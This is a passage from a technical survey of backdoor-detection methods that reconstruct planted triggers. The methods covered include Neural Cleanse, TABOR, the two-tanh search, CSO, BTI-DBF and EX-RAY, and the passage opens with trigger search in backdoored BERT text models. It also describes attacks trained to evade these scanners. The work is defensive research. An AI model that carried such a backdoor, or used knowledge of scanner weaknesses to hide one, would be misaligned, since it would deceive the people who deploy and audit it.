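The most detailed account of this method comes from work on text models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, search for the trigger words of a backdoored language model. They represent each trigger word as a weighted mixture of every entry in the model's dictionary, which has 30,522 entries for BERT. A real word has weight 1 on one entry and 0 on all the others. Without further constraints, the search tends to return a mixture with many small weights, the text equivalent of a faint mask. This mixture flips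 the model's output but doesn't correspond to any word.

A low temperature forces the weights towards a single entry. But Shen and colleagues found that starting with one makes the loss surface so rugged that the search gets stuck on real words with a low ASR. They therefore start with a high temperature and lower it only once the loss is small. If the loss doesn't become small again at the new temperature, they randomize the search, and if the search keeps ending in poor solutions, they go back to a higher temperature. Their method detected backdoors more accurately than four others on about 1,700 text models.

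The rollback rule relies on the true trigger having a very small loss at every temperature, so a large loss indicates a wrong answer. A solid patch planted in an image classifier should have the same property. However, a small loss is less informative for images, because even a clean image classifier has natural triggers that change its prediction on nearly every picture. The rule would detect a search that got stuck, but not one that settled on a natural trigger.

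Another version, the Gumbel-sigmoid, adds random noise to w before applying the curve, so that the search tries nearly binary masks before each pixel's mask value has settled. *MROP* (2026), a defence for neural networks that compress and transmit images, uses it with a sparsity penalty to locate the trigger in a given image, rather than to search a classifier for an unknown trigger.

### Hardening too early

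A hard mask is difficult to correct. Take a pixel that belongs to the planted trigger but starts with w = −1. At T = 1 its mask value is 0.27 and the slope is about 0.2. At T = 0.1 the mask value is 0.00005 and the slope is 0.00045, more than 400 times smaller. Even if the model would respond strongly to that pixel, almost none of the gradient reaches w. The pixel's colour can hardly improve either, because its gradient is multiplied by M. The mask therefore keeps roughly the shape it had when the temperature dropped.

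A heavy B(M) penalty at the start pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, before the search has located the trigger, so the result depends largely on the random starting values.

Tao and colleagues tested an adapted version of an older attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a strictly binary mask. After each round of optimization, the attack permanently switches off the pixels that seem least important. On CIFAR-10, its triggers were on average 17% larger than those from Tao and colleagues' own method, and their ASR was 28% lower. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, its ASR never exceeded 4%, and each search took more than 13 hours. Tao and colleagues attribute the poor triggers to the permanent removal of pixels, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

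The search should first find a soft trigger that works, then harden it in small steps and check the attack success rate after each one.

### Two tanh functions instead of a mask

Tao and colleagues' own solution is to drop the mask. Each colour channel of each pixel has two free numbers, p for brightening and n for darkening. The function

h(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1)

turns each of them into a value between 0 and 1, and the stamped image is

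x′ = clip(x + 255·h(p) − 255·h(n))

where clip keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255. The search minimizes

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + α Σ [max h(p/10) + max h(n/10)]

The sum is over pixel positions and each maximum is over the three colour channels, so changing all three channels of a pixel adds no more to the sum than changing one. The search adjusts α according to the ASR.

The method relies on the flat ends of the tanh curve. At b = −3 the change is 0.6 of a brightness level, which is invisible, and at b = 3 it is more than 254 levels. A pixel is effectively "off" below −3 and "on" above 3, with only a narrow range between them. Dividing by 10 makes the size term much less steep, so it still has a clear slope at b = −3 and keeps pushing an unused pixel further into the "off" range after the picture has stopped changing.

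A single tanh per channel would be simpler, but it doesn't work. If the change is 255·tanh(b), the flat ends stand for maximum brightening and maximum darkening, and "no change" sits at b = 0, where the curve is steepest. The smallest step moves the pixel away from zero. With two functions, "no change" is a flat end of both, and the search can come to rest there. Tao and colleagues tested this on the aeroplane-to-dog pair, with ten runs for each version:

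| Version | Pixels changed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 80.1% |
| No tanh in the size term | 46.4 | 79.7% |
| Brightening only | 84.5 | 72.6% |
| One variable for both directions | 1,024 | 91.0% |

When the search used one variable for both directions, it changed every pixel in the image. The tanh in the size term had a much smaller effect.

The method also restricts the trigger's colours, because it adds a fixed amount to a pixel instead of replacing it as a solid mask would. A channel that is fully "on" ends at 0 or 255 in every photograph, so the method can reproduce a black, white or pure red patch, but not a mid-grey one, since adding the same amount to different photographs gives different greys.

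Tao and colleagues also describe a simplified version, which replaces the tanh in the stamping formula with a straight line cut off at both ends:

x′ = clip(x + clip(255·p) − clip(255·n))

The simplified version is faster, and for natural triggers the results are just as good. For planted triggers, they found the smooth version necessary. They suspect that a backdoored model has a more complicated loss surface because it has to learn the poisoned examples along with the normal ones. Another reason may be that the mask hardens too early. Once p falls below zero in the simplified version, the cross-entropy gives it no gradient, while the size term keeps pushing it down, so the pixel can't easily turn back on.

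### Results on natural triggers

Most of the evidence for the two-tanh search comes from clean models. For the aeroplane-to-dog pair, the search found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and had an ASR of 83%, while the Neural Cleanse trigger changed 725 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. Across all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the average ASR was 78.2% for the two-tanh search and 65.5% for Neural Cleanse.

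On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues paired two source classes, loggerhead turtles and Persian cats, with four target classes. The two-tanh triggers changed between 432 and 822 of the 50,176 pixels and had an average ASR of 62%. The Neural Cleanse triggers all changed more than 25,000 pixels and had an average ASR of 42%. The two-tanh search also took less than half the time, a little over four minutes per trigger. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so one picture changes an ASR by 2 points, but the two-tanh trigger had the higher ASR for all eight pairs.

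Neural Cleanse looks worse when triggers are compared by pixel count than by mask sum, the measure it uses. A pixel with a mask value of 0.05 counts as one changed pixel but adds little to the sum. Averaged over all class pairs on a CIFAR-10 model, the Neural Cleanse masks had a sum of 53, while the two-tanh triggers changed 44 pixels. The scan for backdoors compares mask sums, so a nearly twentyfold difference in pixel count doesn't produce a similar gain in detection.

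Tao and colleagues also used the triggers to harden clean models, by training them on correctly labelled pictures that carried the triggers. A hardened model should need a larger trigger before it makes a mistake. On one SVHN model, hardening with two-tanh triggers, with new ones generated throughout training, increased the average trigger size measured by Neural Cleanse by 121%. Hardening with Neural Cleanse triggers increased it by 39% when they were generated once before training, and by 114% when new ones were generated throughout. Most of the two-tanh triggers' advantage over the 39% result therefore came from the training procedure.

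### Results on planted triggers

The gain is small for planted patches. Tao and colleagues replaced the K-Arm scanner's Neural Cleanse search with the two-tanh search and left the rest unchanged. They tested it on 100 models from each of three TrojAI rounds, half of them backdoored. Accuracy stayed at 85% in the second round, rose from 91% to 92% in the third, and rose from 87% to 89% in the fourth. The largest gain was therefore two models out of 100.

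In the two examples that Tao and colleagues show, the recovered triggers shrank from 381 to 86 changed pixels and from 616 to 351. They don't report precision, recall or F1, so it is unclear whether the smaller triggers match the planted ones any better.

The gain is small partly because the anomaly index, like other comparisons between classes, depends on relative sizes. If a better search made every class's trigger ten times smaller, the index would not change. It improves only if the target class's trigger shrinks more than the others.

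This seems to have happened with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. The pixels that change, and by how much, differ from picture to picture, so no fixed patch can reproduce the trigger. Tao and colleagues downloaded the four backdoored models that WaNet's creators had published and calculated the anomaly index for each:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Two-tanh search |
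|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With the usual threshold of 2, the two-tanh search found all four backdoors and Neural Cleanse found none. Tao and colleagues explain that the models had learned low-level features of the warping, such as curly lines, and that a small patch containing them is enough to activate the backdoor. The search therefore detected the backdoors without recovering the planted triggers.

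They report similar results for two other attacks, tested on fewer models. One attack adds a faint pattern to the whole image. On their CIFAR-10 reimplementation of it, Neural Cleanse gave an index of 0.77 and the two-tanh search gave 2.28. In the other attack, the attacker trains the model to evade Neural Cleanse. The two-tanh search still gave an index of 3.04, and 3.37 when the attacker trained the model to evade it instead.

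Four WaNet models is a small sample, and later papers are less optimistic about inversion for this attack. Wang and colleagues argue in the UNICORN paper that the assumption of a small, fixed pixel pattern doesn't hold for WaNet. *BEAGLE* (2023), which lists the two-tanh search as DualTanh, gives WaNet as an example of why scanning by inversion fails when the defender doesn't know the attack's specifics. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), K-Arm with its original search found 18 of 40 WaNet backdoors on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with no false alarms on 40 clean models. TABOR found 5 of the 20 on MNIST and GTSRB and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean models. That comparison didn't include the two-tanh search.

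Tao and colleagues' WaNet test also included no clean models, so it cannot measure a false alarm rate. A search that finds small triggers better will also find more of them in clean models. In Tao and colleagues' study of normally trained models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors with a high attack success rate, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65.

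## Keeping the trigger away from real object features

A mask can be small, solid and in one piece and still contain a pattern that isn't a backdoor trigger. The search only requires the model to output the candidate class, and a patch can easily achieve that without a backdoor by showing part of a real object from that class or by covering whatever the model uses to recognize the original object. Either kind of patch can cause a false alarm on a clean model. When Liu and colleagues ran the ABS scanner on CIFAR-10 models, for example, it returned a patch resembling antlers for the class "deer", although nobody had planted such a trigger.

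TABOR's blocking term, R₃, only helps against triggers that cover important parts of the image. Antlers drawn in the corner of a picture of a ship don't cover anything important. The model still recognizes the ship with that corner blacked out, so R₃ is close to zero. R₄ and the later pruning step don't reliably remove such features either. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) summarizes TABOR's regularizers as a penalty on triggers that occlude important areas of the image, which is a fair description of R₃.

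Penalizing a trigger for drawing features of the target class requires a measure of how the model represents that class. Later designs compare the model's internal features, because comparing pixels works poorly when features such as antlers can appear anywhere in the image. They split the network into two parts, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the image into a list of feature values (usually the output of one of the last convolutional layers) and h turns those values into a class.

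### A penalty on the target class's own features

A backdoored model can assign an image to the target class because of the trigger or because of the real features of that class. It assigns images to every other class based on real features alone. Yang and colleagues use this difference in class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which adds a penalty when the trigger search relies on the candidate class's real features. With this penalty, the search should need a much larger mask for an ordinary class, while the planted trigger should still work with a mask the same size as before.

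CSO begins by estimating the real features of each class t. From ten clean images u of that class, it fits a soft mask v over the feature values that minimizes

Σᵤ [ℓ(yₜ, h(v ⊙ g(u))) − ℓ(yₜ, h((1 − v) ⊙ g(u)))]

The result is low if the model can recognize the class from the features that v keeps and can't recognize it from the rest. During the search, CSO compares each stamped image x′ with the features it kept:

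Cₜ(x′) = averageᵤ max(0, cos(g(x′), v ⊙ g(u)))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. With weight μ, the Neural Cleanse loss becomes

Σₓ [ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + μ Cₜ(x′)] + λ‖M‖₁

Suppose a model has only three features, which respond to antlers, fur and a planted patch. Deer images give (4, 3, 0), and v keeps the first two values. A ship with antlers drawn in the corner might give (4, 3, 1), whose cosine with v is 0.98. A ship with the planted patch might give (0, 1, 5), whose cosine with v is 0.12. The penalty therefore pushes the search away from the antlers but hardly discourages it from finding the patch.

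The detection statistic is still the mask size. CSO changes only which masks the search finds.

Yang and colleagues set μ to 0.01 for Neural Cleanse, to roughly balance the penalty with the rest of the loss. At that weight, the weighted penalty is only 0.0086 higher for the antlers in the example than for the patch, about as much as the cross-entropy rises when the model's confidence drops from 99% to just over 98%. The penalty can therefore have little influence until the trigger works on nearly every image.

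For a linear classifier, the argument behind CSO is exact. Suppose each clean class's weight vector is a sum of its own training images with non-negative weights, as in a linear support vector machine, and the target class's vector also includes an image with the trigger. If the search may only use inputs orthogonal to the class's own clean images, every clean class scores zero. The target class's score depends only on the part of the triggered image that isn't a combination of its clean images. In a deep network, CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint and ten images instead of the whole class, so the guarantee no longer holds.

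Measurements on CIFAR-10 models with BadNets patches support the assumption, though. Images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.32 to the target class's real features, compared with 0.39 for images from other classes without the patch and 0.56 for the target's own images. So the patch makes the model assign images to the target class without making their features more like that class's.

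For each dataset and attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models and scanned each one five times. They poisoned about the minimum number of training images needed for a working backdoor (0.1% of the training images for the CIFAR-10 patch), which makes detection unusually hard. The table shows their results converted to error rates, with Neural Cleanse first and Neural Cleanse with CSO second. A backdoor counts as missed if the scan identifies the wrong class.

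| Dataset | Clean runs flagged | Patch backdoors missed | All backdoors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% / 30% | 23% / 15% | 52% / 37% |
| GTSRB | 38% / 26% | 31% / 22% | 43% / 31% |
| TinyImageNet | 90% / 72% | 5% / 0% | 39% / 31% |

The patch column averages three versions of BadNets. In the first, the patch works on images of every class. In the second, it works only on images from one or seven chosen classes. In the third and hardest version, the attacker also stamps the patch on images from the remaining classes but leaves their labels correct, so that the model learns to ignore it there. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found the single-source backdoor in 94% of runs without these correctly labeled patched images and in 48% with them. With CSO, the detection rates were 90% and 66%.

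CSO therefore missed fewer backdoors on all three datasets but didn't reliably reduce false alarms. On CIFAR-10, false alarms rose by one run out of 50, which is too small a change to be meaningful but shows no improvement. On TinyImageNet, the scan flags 72% of clean runs, so it is still of little use. The evaluation measures detection but not the overlap between the recovered and planted masks, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improves fidelity.

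CSO helped more in a detector called MMBD, which searches for any input that puts one class as far ahead of the others as possible. With CSO, false alarms fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. But MMBD has no mask or pattern, so the defender doesn't get a trigger to inspect.

Yang and colleagues also tested MMBD on planted triggers that look like the target class. They chose "dog" as the target and blended random 8×8 crops of a dog's face into the poisoned images. At 80% strength, MMBD with CSO still found the backdoor in 90% of runs. This is reassuring, but Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern and might give different results.

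### Searching in the features that are left

BTI-DBF sorts the model's features into benign ones and the rest before it looks for a trigger at all. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, fit a single mask m for the whole model, using clean images x of all classes with their true labels y:

Σₓ [ℓ(y, h(m ⊙ g(x))) − ℓ(y, h((1 − m) ⊙ g(x)))]

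CSO later used the same formula one class at a time. BTI-DBF then trains a small network G that repaints an image, and minimizes

Σₓ [‖(g(x) − g(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(g(x) − g(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖]

while keeping G(x) within a fixed distance of x. The repainted image should have the same benign features as the original and differ as much as possible in the others. If those others are the backdoor's features, changing them should activate it.

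The formula doesn't contain a target class. The defender runs the repainted images through the model and takes the most common output as the target, so one search replaces the 43 that Neural Cleanse needs on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 this took about a minute. G can change the whole picture, which is a drawback for trigger restoration. Without a mask, precision and recall don't apply. Xu, Huang and colleagues instead measure the distance in feature space between the repainted images and the truly triggered ones.

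In tests on patch triggers, BTI-DBF and Neural Cleanse performed about equally well. Both identified the right target class in every run on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF did so in 94% of runs on GTSRB and 98% on ImageNet, compared with 100% and 96% for Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF's feature distance was slightly smaller on CIFAR-10 (7.81 against 8.20), about half as large on GTSRB and equal on ImageNet. Its large gains were on attacks that don't use a patch. Without the step that first separates the features, BTI-DBF identified the right class for only 68% of the CIFAR-10 patches.

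These runs were all on backdoored models, and as published, BTI-DBF names a class for any model. When Yang and colleagues tested it on clean ones, they had to add a threshold for the share of repainted images that land in the most common class. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, flagged every clean run and missed 28% of the patches that work on every class. Requiring all the images to land in one class still flagged 60% of the clean runs and missed 88% of those patches. (The most common class always has a share of at least 1/K, so the lower threshold should flag practically everything. Yet 68% of the clean TinyImageNet runs passed, which is hard to explain.)

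Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a different problem in *BAN*, where BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets patches and none of 20 backdoored with a faint image blended into the picture. It found 39 of 40 backdoors from two more advanced attacks and flagged no clean model. Its zero false alarms here and Yang and colleagues' 100% probably reflect the rules each group used to call a model clean more than the search.

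They attribute the missed patches to the formula's lack of a limit on the size of m. If m is 1 everywhere, the model still recognizes clean images well from the "benign" features, and the remaining features are all zeros. In a model with a BadNets patch, the entries of m added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The loss on the remaining features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 that a random guess among ten classes would give. The formula rewards such a high loss, but an m this large leaves the second step with almost no features in which to look for a backdoor.

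The remedy is a familiar size penalty, λ₁‖m‖₁, on the feature mask. With it, the sum for the BadNets model fell to 2,259, and detections rose from 5 to 18 of the 20 patches and from 0 to 20 of the blended images. However, the loss on clean images was 0.21 for the features that m kept and 0.26 for those it left out. The leftover features could recognize the objects almost as well, so they weren't just backdoor features. The penalty may help mainly because it gives the search more freedom.

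The repaired version of BTI-DBF did worse than Neural Cleanse and TABOR on patch triggers. Across three network types, each with 20 clean models and 20 backdoored with patches, it raised 9 false alarms and missed 7 backdoors. Neural Cleanse and TABOR each raised no false alarms and missed 4 backdoors. All 9 false alarms were on the two network types that Xu, Liu and colleagues didn't use when comparing the repaired version with the original.

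CSO's feature mask has no size penalty either and could fill up in the same way. CSO would then compare the stamped image with all the features of the target class's images, including ones that other classes share, which would make the penalty less precise. The damage should be smaller than in BTI-DBF, though, because CSO's search doesn't need the leftover features.

### Checking the trigger after the search

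EX-RAY checks triggers that another scanner has found, without changing the loss. Given a trigger that makes the model classify images of a victim class V as class T, it tests whether the trigger is just the ordinary difference between V and T, such as a junco's beak added to a hummingbird.

Liu and colleagues define that difference with a swap. Take the features of a V image and of a T image, and look for the smallest feature mask D such that

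h((1 − D) ⊙ g(x_V) + D ⊙ g(x_T)) = T

h(D ⊙ g(x_V) + (1 − D) ⊙ g(x_T)) = V

Copying the features in D from the T image into the V image must make the model classify the V image as T, and copying them the other way must make it classify the T image as V. The search minimizes the sum of D's entries plus a cross-entropy term for each condition. Each term has a large weight while its condition fails and a small one once it holds. EX-RAY handles whole sets of images by pairing them at random.

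The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also succeed by suppressing V's features, for example by covering the object. Copying features only from T to V may not reveal which features of V the trigger removed. Swapping both ways lets EX-RAY recognize both drawn and covering triggers. On TrojAI's second round, the two one-way versions kept 157 and 134 of the 276 polygon backdoors, and the two-way version kept 198.

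EX-RAY computes one mask D₁ between V and T, and another mask D₂ between V images with and without the trigger. It declares the trigger natural if the two overlap enough:

Σ min(D₁, D₂) > β · min(Σ D₁, Σ D₂)

For example, D₁ = (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and D₂ = (1, 0.5, 0, 1) each sum to 2.5 and overlap by 1.5, or 60%. With β = 0.5, EX-RAY would classify this trigger as natural. Because the optimizer can find different masks that have the same effect, EX-RAY also swaps D₁ and D₂ and checks whether each one flips more than 80% of the other's images.

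The table shows the errors on models with patch triggers, before and after the check.

| Scanner and models | False alarms | Backdoors missed |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 22 → 78 of 276 |
| ABS, TrojAI round 3 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 17 → 52 of 252 |
| ABS, TrojAI round 4 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 6 → 38 of 143 |
| ABS, ImageNet | 7 → 0 of 17 | 0 → 0 of 7 |
| Neural Cleanse, TrojAI round 2 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 96 → 149 of 276 |

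(For Neural Cleanse, Liu and colleagues list 252 backdoored models, but their accuracy figures only work out with 276, the number of polygon models in that round.)

ABS initially raised so many false alarms partly because Liu and colleagues let it search for large triggers, so that it would miss few backdoors. The fourth round was worse because it provided only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20, and a trigger is easier to find by accident when it has fewer images to flip.

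In one of EX-RAY's mistakes, V and T looked so similar to a clean model that a few arbitrary pixels were enough to make the model confuse them. Those pixels didn't resemble any real difference between the classes, so EX-RAY classified them as a planted trigger. In another mistake, the trigger planted in a backdoored model was a red polygon, and the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural and the model as clean.

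An attacker could try to make triggered images hard to distinguish from real images of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a backdoored model to produce similar features for both. EX-RAY still caught the backdoor, but only with settings that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models at moderate attack strength and 65% at high strength. At high strength, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images also dropped from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

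### Loss, feature space or afterwards

A check after the search can only remove warnings, so it can't find a backdoor that the scanner missed, and it adds a miss whenever it classifies a planted trigger as natural. A penalty in the loss changes what the search finds, so it can reduce both false alarms and missed backdoors, as CSO did on GTSRB and TinyImageNet. But CSO reduced false alarms far less than EX-RAY did.

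Whether EX-RAY's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a buyer scans 1,000 models, 50 of them backdoored, and Neural Cleanse makes errors at the rates from the second TrojAI round. It flags about 571 clean models and 33 backdoored ones, so about one warning in 18 is correct. With EX-RAY, it flags about 126 clean models and 23 backdoored ones, so about one warning in six or seven is correct, but ten more backdoors get through. A buyer who has to investigate every warning will probably prefer adding EX-RAY, while one who can reject any suspicious model may not.

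The evidence is also stronger for some methods than for others. EX-RAY's false alarm rates come from more than 500 clean models per round, while CSO's come from ten per dataset. BTI-DBF's results on patch triggers are contradictory, and its main advantages are speed and the ability to find triggers that aren't patches.

A defender can combine CSO with EX-RAY, since EX-RAY accepts a trigger from any search and checks it in about 12 seconds. The two might overlap a good deal, though, because both reject triggers that resemble the target class. EX-RAY also makes it safer to search for large triggers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, presents it mainly for this purpose.

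### Should a scan report natural triggers?

CSO and EX-RAY treat natural triggers as something to get rid of, but Tao and colleagues, in their study of normally trained models, argue that they are a real weakness. By their definition, a model has a backdoor, whether or not anyone planted the trigger, if four conditions hold: the model is accurate, the trigger sends images to the attacker's class, the same change works on most images, and a person would still see the original object.

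By this definition, natural backdoors are very common. Tao and colleagues' detectors found 315 in the 56 downloaded models, while DualTanh found 65. Many were smaller than typical planted triggers, and so harder to notice, though not all were patches. An attacker who can download the model can search for such a trigger without touching the training data.

The condition about human perception distinguishes two cases that mask size can't. If the trigger covers the whole traffic sign, or pastes a deer over most of the ship, a person would change their answer too, so the model's mistake isn't interesting and a scan can reasonably discard the trigger. If a small beak in the corner makes the model classify a hummingbird as a junco, a person still sees a hummingbird, so the trigger is harder to dismiss.

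Liu and colleagues would still not count a natural trigger when deciding whether a model is backdoored. They compare a backdoor scanner to a virus scanner, which people stop trusting if it keeps raising false warnings, and they argue that a supplier shouldn't be blamed because two birds look alike. They also expect natural triggers to be harder to remove. They retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered trigger. For planted backdoors, the average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage points. For natural ones, the size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

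Tao and colleagues are more optimistic about repair. They report that retraining on the triggers from their own detectors removes the natural backdoors they studied and lowers accuracy by less than 2 points. Reese and colleagues also consider natural triggers useful, because they can reveal a bad shortcut the model has learned, such as associating cows with grass, which the developer can then fix.

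The disagreement is mostly about what the report is for. Natural triggers need to be kept out of the verdict if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, but included if the buyer wants to know whether someone can fool it with a sticker. EX-RAY can serve both purposes if the scan lists the triggers it classifies as natural separately, with their size and attack success rate. This also limits the harm when EX-RAY is wrong, because the red polygon would still be in the report, though under the wrong heading. CSO is less suited to this because its penalty steers the search away from natural triggers, so a buyer who cares about them would also need to run the search without the penalty.

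## Setting the weights and testing whether a term helps

Each penalty has a weight that sets its influence relative to the rest of the loss. If the weight is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the search reduces the penalty but lowers the attack success rate. *InverTune*, whose loss has four weighted parts, reports that when two of them were weighted too heavily, the search concentrated on trigger size and the recovered trigger worked less well.

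A weight that suits one model may not suit another, so Neural Cleanse, TABOR and the two-tanh search all adjust their weights as they run, based on the ASR.

### The schedules

In Neural Cleanse, the user sets a target attack success rate (ASR), which was 99% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. While the trigger flips more than 99% of the clean images, the search raises λ to shrink the mask. When the ASR drops below 99%, the search lowers λ until the ASR returns to the target. Wang and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference to detection.

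Tao and colleagues also adjust their single weight α according to the ASR. In their comparisons, they ran both their own search and Neural Cleanse for 1,000 epochs with an ASR threshold of 90%. A lower threshold allows smaller masks, so mask sizes from a 90% run and a 99% run aren't comparable, even if the two runs lead to the same verdict.

TABOR has six weights to adjust, and Guo and colleagues change them all together:

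1. Start all six weights at small values.
2. Run the search with these weights and stamp the resulting trigger on a set of clean images.
3. If the ASR has reached a threshold φ, multiply all six weights by a step m. Otherwise, divide all six by m.
4. Repeat from step 2 until each of the four penalties changes by less than ε from one round to the next.

The preprint gives no values for φ, m or ε, so anyone who reimplements TABOR has to choose them. It does give the starting weights, and the values that Guo and colleagues tried in their sensitivity test:

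| Weight | What it penalizes | GTSRB | ImageNet and LFW | Sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Size of the mask | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ |
| λ₂ | Size of the leftover colours | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ |
| λ₃ | Roughness of the mask | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ |
| λ₄ | Roughness of the leftover colours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ |
| λ₅ | Blocking the key object | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ |
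| λ₆ | A trigger that fails on its own | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ |

This example shows how the schedule behaves with the GTSRB weights, m = 10 and φ = 99%. Its ASRs and mask sizes are invented.

| Round | λ₁ | λ₆ | ASR | Mask size | λ₁ × mask size | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 100% | 400 | 0.0004 | multiply |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 100% | 300 | 0.003 | multiply |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 99.6% | 90 | 0.009 | multiply |
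| 4 | 10⁻³ | 10 | 97% | 30 | 0.03 | divide |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 99.2% | 50 | 0.005 | multiply |

From here the weights may alternate between the values of rounds 4 and 5. The search should therefore save the smallest mask that met the threshold, here the one from round 5. It could also use a smaller step once the weights start alternating.

The stopping rule is a problem in this example because each penalty in the preprint includes its own weight, so the penalty changes whenever the weight does. With ε = 0.01, the mask-size part of R₁ counts as stable in rounds 2 and 3, when the mask is still shrinking fast, and as unstable in rounds 4 and 5, when the schedule has reached the right range. Comparing the penalties without their weights would avoid this.

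The common step also preserves the ratios between the starting weights. On GTSRB, λ₆ starts at 10,000 times λ₁, while on ImageNet it starts at only 10 times. When the GTSRB search has raised λ₁ to ImageNet's starting value, λ₆ is 10, so the loss gives the trigger on its black background ten times the weight of a single stamped photograph.

In the sensitivity test on one GTSRB model, TABOR's restored triggers hardly changed, and Neural Cleanse was just as stable with four starting values of λ between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁷. A working schedule should make Neural Cleanse stable, because it can correct a single weight that starts at a bad value. The test leaves out the value of λ₁ that Guo and colleagues used for GTSRB, which is ten times smaller than the lowest value they tried.

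### What a fixed ASR does to the comparison between classes

Only mask size could tell the classes apart in the CLIP models that Jindal and colleagues scanned, because of the Neural Cleanse schedule. The schedule weakens the size penalty for each class until the trigger flips nearly every image, so every class reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99%. In the four backdoored models they show, the ASR of the target class's trigger was about half a percentage point below that of the best other class.

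The detector CLIP-Inspector limits the size of the change and compares the attack success rate (ASR) across classes. It optimizes a trigger for each class for 32 steps, changing each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels. In four backdoored models, the target class's trigger reached an ASR between 73% and 99%, while no other class exceeded 29%. In the clean model, the highest ASR was 34%.

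Over 50 models, CLIP-Inspector had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.687 for the two-tanh search and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. Most of the attacks in the test alter the whole image, and one limits its trigger to the same 4 brightness levels that CLIP-Inspector allows, so these results don't show that fixing the size would work better for patches.

A fixed ASR threshold also causes problems when the planted trigger doesn't reach it. One of the attacks, SIBA, changes only about 3% of the pixels, and its triggers had an average ASR of 66% over the ten datasets. A search that requires 99% can't stop at such a trigger even if it finds it exactly. It has to add pixels, which lower the precision and make the target class look more like the others. A lower threshold would help, but it could let weaker natural triggers through with small masks.

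Mask sizes are comparable only once the search has settled for every class. On the face recognizer with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3, and the anomaly index barely changed (3.92 instead of 3.91).

That shortcut depends on the target class standing out early. Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI model whose target class had a larger mask than many other classes until the fifth round of optimization. A scan that dropped the large masks after the first round could have discarded the target class. K-Arm eventually found it because it also accounts for how fast each mask is shrinking.

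### Testing a new term

To test whether adding a penalty P to the Neural Cleanse loss helps, the basic experiment changes the objective and keeps everything else the same, including the models, clean images, random starting points, number of steps and class score. If the score changes too, any improvement may come from the score alone. In the NC++ comparison, most of TABOR's additional correct verdicts came from the changed score. When P comes with a new score, the experiment needs all four combinations of old and new objective and score to show whether each change works without the other.

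To compare loss functions, Jindal and colleagues changed only the loss in CLIP-Inspector and kept the images and the optimization budget the same. CLIP-Inspector's original loss maximizes the margin between the candidate class's score and the highest score of any other class. They replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy or the candidate class's raw score. The table shows the average ASR of the recovered triggers on backdoored models from four datasets, all with the same type of attack.

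| Loss | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 91.1% | 4.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5% | 5.3% |
| Raw score | 77.7% | 5.4% |

The margin gave the best triggers, but all three losses left a gap of more than 70 points between the target and the average of the other classes. The gain in ASR may therefore have changed few verdicts, though the table doesn't include verdicts. An experiment on a new penalty should report verdicts and fidelity separately, since a penalty can improve one without the other.

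A weight schedule makes even this kind of experiment harder to interpret. If P makes it harder to flip the images, the ASR drops and the schedule lowers λ. The mask may then grow because the size penalty is weaker, and someone looking only at the masks would attribute the growth to P. Reporting the final λ for each run would reveal this. Repeating the comparison with λ fixed at the same value for both objectives also helps.

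When the loss has several penalties, the experimenter should set each weight to zero in turn and leave the others in place. Varying the weights a hundredfold, as Guo and colleagues did, shows whether the user has to tune them carefully, but not what happens without a term.

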